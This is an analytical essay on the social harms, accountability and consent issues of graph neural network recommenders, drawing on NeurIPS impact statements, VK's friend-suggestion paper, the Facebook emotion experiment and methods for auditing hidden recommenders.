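In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. Authors who foresaw no such consequences could say so. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society.

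The organisers' later guidance expects authors to mention a harm only if there is "a direct path" to it from their work. For example, a better image generator has a direct path to fake pictures of real people, but a general method for training neural networks does not. By this test, a program that plans how to shift opinion clearly needs a discussion of misuse, and message passing in general does not. A recommender trained on clicks is harder to classify, because the possible harm comes from its normal use.

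Researchers have used the 2020 statements to study how their colleagues think about harm. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 and found that authors varied in how specific and how certain they were about consequences. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some authors recommended ways to reduce the harm. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. They concluded that a requirement to write such statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness about how reviewers use them.

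Carina Prunkl, Ashurst and others (2021) examined the policy, drawing on experience with ethics boards and research funders. They thought it could help researchers anticipate harm and strengthen norms of responsible research. They also warned that researchers had no established good practice to follow, that social and institutional pressures could distort what people wrote, and that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

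This research describes what authors wrote in their statements but does not show whether writing them changed what they built. NeurIPS required the statements from everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Authors also submitted the statement with the finished paper, after they had chosen their data and measures of success.

### What authors wrote about manipulation and filter bubbles

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues, presents a standard set of tests for comparing GNN designs and includes an early warning about the misuse of GNNs. In the "Broader Impact" section of the 2020 version, they list benefits such as better recommendations, drug discovery and the monitoring of hate speech. They then warn that models built to monitor fake news could help bad actors to spread it, or could serve for "manipulating behaviour based on network effects".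 They also raise concerns about the collection and storage of sensitive personal data.

The warning had no visible effect on the tests. The only real social network among the eight data sets links about 236,000 scientists who have written papers together, and models are scored only on how well they predict future collaborations. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often determine the direction of research, and they ask users to consider the harm that such systems can do, but a researcher could reach the top of the rankings without doing so.

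Chang, Agarwal and McCallum (2024), in *To Copy, or not to Copy*, discuss a more ordinary harm. They found that models that predict a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones are poor at identifying when the user wants the same item again. They improved the predictions by scoring items already in the user's history separately from new ones. With one common model, their best version improved ranking quality by an average of 10 per cent on data with repeated items and 24 per cent on data without them. Their recommender is not a GNN, so its relevance to GNNs is unknown.

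In a section on ethics, they describe a user who keeps watching conspiracy videos. Recommending another video from the same set might make the system more accurate but also deepen the user's isolation and polarise society. They call breaking the filter bubble an open problem and "out of the scope of this paper".

Chang and colleagues tested a simple rule that never recommends an item twice. The rule improved one model's score from 4.8 to 5.4 on data without repeats, but cut it from 31.6 to 10.2 on data where people return to the same items. It would also do little for a viewer of conspiracy videos, who could still get an endless supply of new ones. To measure the harm they describe, the researchers would have needed to group items by subject and count how often recommendations stayed within a group. A later comparison of LightGCN with matrix factorisation did something similar with communities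 of users and items.

Programs that plan how opinions spread can be misused most directly. In a paragraph on social impact in their 2024 paper on choosing whom to give accurate information, Muppasani and colleagues write that their methods can "exert control on information spread", and support their use by "authorized information providers". They add that an adversary might use the same methods to take control away from an authorised party.

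This assumes that the authorised party is telling the truth. In their model, accurate information is an opinion of +1 and misinformation is an opinion of −1, so the program would promote a false claim in the same way if its operator labelled it +1. A government can be both the authorised provider and the source of the falsehood. The inputs also favour powerful users. The planner needs each person's opinion, number of connections and distance to the nearest misinformed person, which a platform, or a state with access to one, could estimate far more easily than an independent fact-checker could.

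Muppasani and colleagues propose no specific safeguards and end by calling for more research. They released their code and data. The US Air Force's research office paid for part of the work. This shows that interest in controlling the spread of information extends beyond social media companies, though it is not evidence of bad intent.

### What companies discuss and what they release

The limitations section of VK's 2026 paper on friend suggestions covers only technical problems. Utushkin and colleagues explain that the model works poorly for new users and that its embeddings become out of date between updates. They also consider later use, noting that their methods would also work on graphs that join users to items, but they do not discuss unwanted contact, compulsive use or political effects. They do disclose how they used AI to help write the paper. This suggests that authors will make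 a disclosure when it is a normal part of publishing, though it is weak evidence of how much thought they give it.

Snapchat, LinkedIn and Meta likewise left well-being out of their published live tests. Zhao and colleagues report that Snapchat uses GNNs to detect abuse, which is a benefit, but this does not show whether the friend suggestions built with the same software expose people to abuse.

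Snapchat has released the code for GiGL, a library that handles graphs with tens of billions of edges or more and works with popular academic software. VK has released its tools for training its model and updating the embeddings. Such a system now needs little computing power. One machine with eight graphics processors trained VK's model in 63 hours, then computed embeddings for all 194 million users in under seven hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, the training run would cost about $1,000, not counting development and failed attempts.

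Part of the saving comes from storing what the model learns about each user more compactly. VK's engineers build each user's list of numbers from three entries in a shared table instead of storing a separate list for everyone. This cut the table from 203 gigabytes to 2 without making the predictions worse.

Data are much harder to obtain than computing power. VK trained the model on its own users' friendships and responses to suggestions, and the release includes the software but not those records. The code is therefore of little use to a lone manipulator without a social network, but it could save months of engineering for another platform or a government that controls one.

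VK's tests also support the concern that Dwivedi and colleagues raised about personal data. The model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, when it had only each user's age, gender and number of friends. It did so 60 per cent of the time when it had only the graph and the learned lists. The pattern of friendships was a better predictor than the profile, so deleting names and ages from a graph would preserve most of its predictive value.

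### Who is responsible

Researchers who develop general methods can argue that the methods are neutral, and this is largely true of the mathematics. Dwivedi and colleagues used the same graph attention design to predict a chemical property of molecules, classify pictures and predict which scientists will collaborate. Snapchat's library lets engineers define which pairs of nodes count as good matches, so one team could train a model on clicks and another on friendships that are still active a year later.

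The argument is weaker for methods with a narrower purpose. A program for choosing whom to influence has few other uses. LightGCN is in between, because it is useful mainly for recommendations but does not determine what those recommendations should achieve. Researchers also make choices when they evaluate a method. If a benchmark rewards only the accurate prediction of past behaviour, people will develop recommenders that reproduce that behaviour.

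Critics can argue that the harm was foreseeable, since the 2020 warning shows that some researchers did foresee manipulation. But knowing that manipulation could happen is different from having good reason to expect it, and nobody has yet documented a case of deliberate steering with a GNN. Narrower recommendations and compulsive use were easier to predict, because a recommender can cause them while working as intended, without a bad actor. They are also the harms that researchers could most reasonably have tested for.

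The political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty in 1980 as "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. VK's ranker uses an attention method from academic researchers, a storage technique from others, an open-source graph library, and VK's own code and data. If it suggested a predator to a child, no contributor would have caused the contact alone.

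The contributors to this outcome are not equally responsible, because they had very different power to prevent it. VK could see and filter its suggestions, while the inventors of the attention method could not. VK also chose what to reward, and a different training label would have changed the results without any change in the published method. On the evidence about how these systems work, the company that deploys a recommender is most responsible for its effects.

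Even inside a company, however, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. VK's final ranking model already learned from accepted suggestions, and Utushkin and colleagues write that they "adopt this labelling for the GNN as a given". This is sensible engineering because both models then learn the same task, but it means that the people who built the GNN took its goal from an existing system. Engineers in that position may have little authority to change the goal, so the responsibility also extends to the managers who set it and decide whether to launch.

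There is also no clear line between researchers who invent methods and companies that use them. All three inventors of GraphSAGE co-wrote the 2018 paper on Pinterest's PinSage, which used a version of their method to make recommendations to millions of people. Two of the three researchers who wrote the paper on repeated recommendations did the work at a university but gave Amazon addresses when they published it. Researchers who help to deploy a method can't defend themselves by saying that somebody else chose how to use it.

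### Consent and the Facebook emotion experiment

Companies can learn about harm only by studying people, which raises the question of consent. The best-known dispute is over an experiment published in 2014 by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words.

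People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. The reverse happened when Facebook hid negative posts. The change was about one emotional word in every thousand. The results are good evidence that the feed affected what people wrote but weaker evidence that it affected how they felt, because someone might avoid a cheerful tone when friends seem gloomy.

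Nobody had told the users about the experiment, but Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. US rules require both in federally funded research, but Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by them.

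A serious argument in Facebook's defence is that it constantly changed its feed without asking anyone, and using a control group to measure a change's effects does not make the change more dangerous. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported that many people object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. A strict consent rule that applied only to experiments could encourage companies to make changes without measuring their effects.

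In the emotion experiment, researchers hid positive posts partly to find out whether people would become more negative. That gave them a particular reason, absent from a routine comparison of two products, to ask permission and to exclude anyone at risk. Similar concerns apply when a company withholds a safety feature from a control group, as TikTok reportedly did with changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

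Consent is possible, but it makes research smaller and slower. Hancock later helped run the trial that moved hostile posts up or down on X, for which 1,256 people knowingly installed a browser extension. The Facebook experiment had more than 500 times as many participants, and volunteers may differ from other users. VK's live test ran on ordinary traffic, which avoids this possible bias, but Utushkin and colleagues do not mention consent or a way to opt out.

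### What would be lost by withholding the methods

Programs that look for ways to reduce polarisation also use GNNs, though reversing their objective could make them increase it. Independent researchers need the same methods to work out what platforms are doing. These uses make the case for no longer publishing GNN methods weaker than it would be if the methods were useful only for manipulation.

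In *Why am I seeing this?*, Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify a hidden recommender from users' behaviour alone. They argue that audits with test accounts cover few users for a short time, may not reflect the platform as a whole, and work poorly when the recommender keeps changing. Direct inspection avoids some of these problems but requires the company's cooperation.

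Their method treats each possible recommender as a hypothesis. For a hypothesis $R$, the researchers simulate what each user would have seen and train a GNN to predict what the users did next. They then measure the prediction error on data that the GNN has not seen:

$$L(R) = -\sum_{i} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, R)$$

Here $x_i$ is the past behaviour relevant to interaction $i$, $y_i$ is what happened, and $P$ is the probability that the GNN gave to that outcome. Suppose two people interacted, and the GNN gave this a probability of 90 per cent under one hypothesis and 60 per cent under another. The errors are then 0.11 and 0.51. The method picks the recommender with the lowest total error.

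To test this, the researchers needed data from a recommender they already knew. They used a large database of computer science papers in place of a social network and treated joint authorship as the interaction. First they trained a model of how authors choose collaborators. Because real choices may already reflect unknown recommendations, they gave this model artificial recommendations based on what each author went on to do, plus some noise. They then combined the model with a known recommender to generate artificial behaviour, and checked whether their method could identify the recommender.

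*Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations* (Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the true recommender was LightGCN. The table gives the average error and its standard deviation over five splits of the data.

| Recommender assumed | Average error | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (the true one) | 0.090 ± 0.058 | 98.4% |
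| NAIS, a method based on similar items | 0.145 ± 0.090 | 96.4% |
| Recommendations based on future behaviour | 0.155 ± 0.095 | 95.4% |
| Popular papers on the author's topics | 0.412 ± 0.110 | 85.1% |
| No recommender | 0.428 ± 0.053 | 84.5% |
| Most popular papers | 0.477 ± 0.204 | 75.6% |

The method clearly distinguished LightGCN from a list of popular papers. LightGCN's lead over NAIS was small compared with the variation between splits, so this table alone is not strong evidence that the method can tell a GNN from another personalised recommender. The researchers report that the true recommender also came first in their other tests. In the 2025 version it came first in most cases, and the only exception was the recommender based on future behaviour, which no real platform could use.

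The test was also easier than a real audit. The researchers generated the behaviour with a model like the one they used to analyse it, and the correct answer was always on the list of candidates. A real platform may combine several models, change them every week or add a rule for its owner's posts. If none of the candidates matched, the method would still pick the nearest one. Choosing a collaborator over a year is also very different from deciding whether to watch the next video.

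Even so, this use of GNNs could make platforms more accountable, and it depends on published work. Guidotti and colleagues used LightGCN as one of their candidate models and released their own code. If researchers had kept such methods secret, the companies would still have their own versions, but auditors would have fewer methods to use.

The auditing method's model of how users respond to different recommenders could help a regulator predict harm, but it could also help a platform find the recommender that changes behaviour most. Neither paper discusses the second possibility.

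### What researchers and companies could do

Measuring well-being as well as engagement in live tests would be the most informative change, but it requires large samples. Leaving Facebook had an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, and a test would need about 4,400 survey answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. One upgrade to a GNN would probably have a much smaller effect. To detect 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 answers per group. If one user in 20 responded, it would have to invite about 6.3 million people across the two groups.

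Most academics could not study that many people, but they would make up only about 3 per cent of the users in VK's graph. People who answer surveys may not be typical, and a survey after two weeks could miss slower effects. Companies could reduce both problems by repeating the survey and comparing the answers with behaviour such as setting time limits. They could also ask for permission first, though the sample would then be less representative.

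Reporting harms beside gains would take less work, because platforms already record some of the relevant information. VK logs each time a user hides a suggested friend, so its engineers could have reported whether the new model increased the proportion of suggestions hidden. The model also uses each person's age, so the company could count how often it suggests adults to children. Neither figure would capture every harm, but a large increase in either would be a good reason to delay a launch. Conferences could encourage this by expecting papers with live results to include at least one measure of harm, even if that measure did not change.

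Companies have a clear reason to resist disclosing harms, since what they publish could become evidence in court. If a conference required disclosure from every company, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage, but a company could still avoid the rule by not publishing. The rule would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to assess risks, such as the one in the Digital Services Act.

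Staged release means publishing part of a system first and the rest only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions over nine months. It suits large trained models that are expensive to reproduce. It offers less protection for GNN methods, since LightGCN's update fits on one line and a competent engineer could rebuild it quickly. Researchers would do better to restrict trained models and detailed data about real people. Inside a company, a gradual launch could be more useful if engineers decide in advance which results would make them stop.

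Access for auditors would help most with harms that outsiders cannot measure. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large platforms under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to study serious risks to society. With records of what people were shown, Guidotti and colleagues could test their method on a real recommender and measure how often it is wrong.

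Publishing such records would be unsafe even without names. In 2009 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched an anonymous graph of Twitter users with public data from the photo site Flickr. Using little more than the pattern of connections, they re-identified about a third of the people with accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12 per cent. Auditors would therefore need to work on a secure system where they could run tests and take away the results but not the graph.
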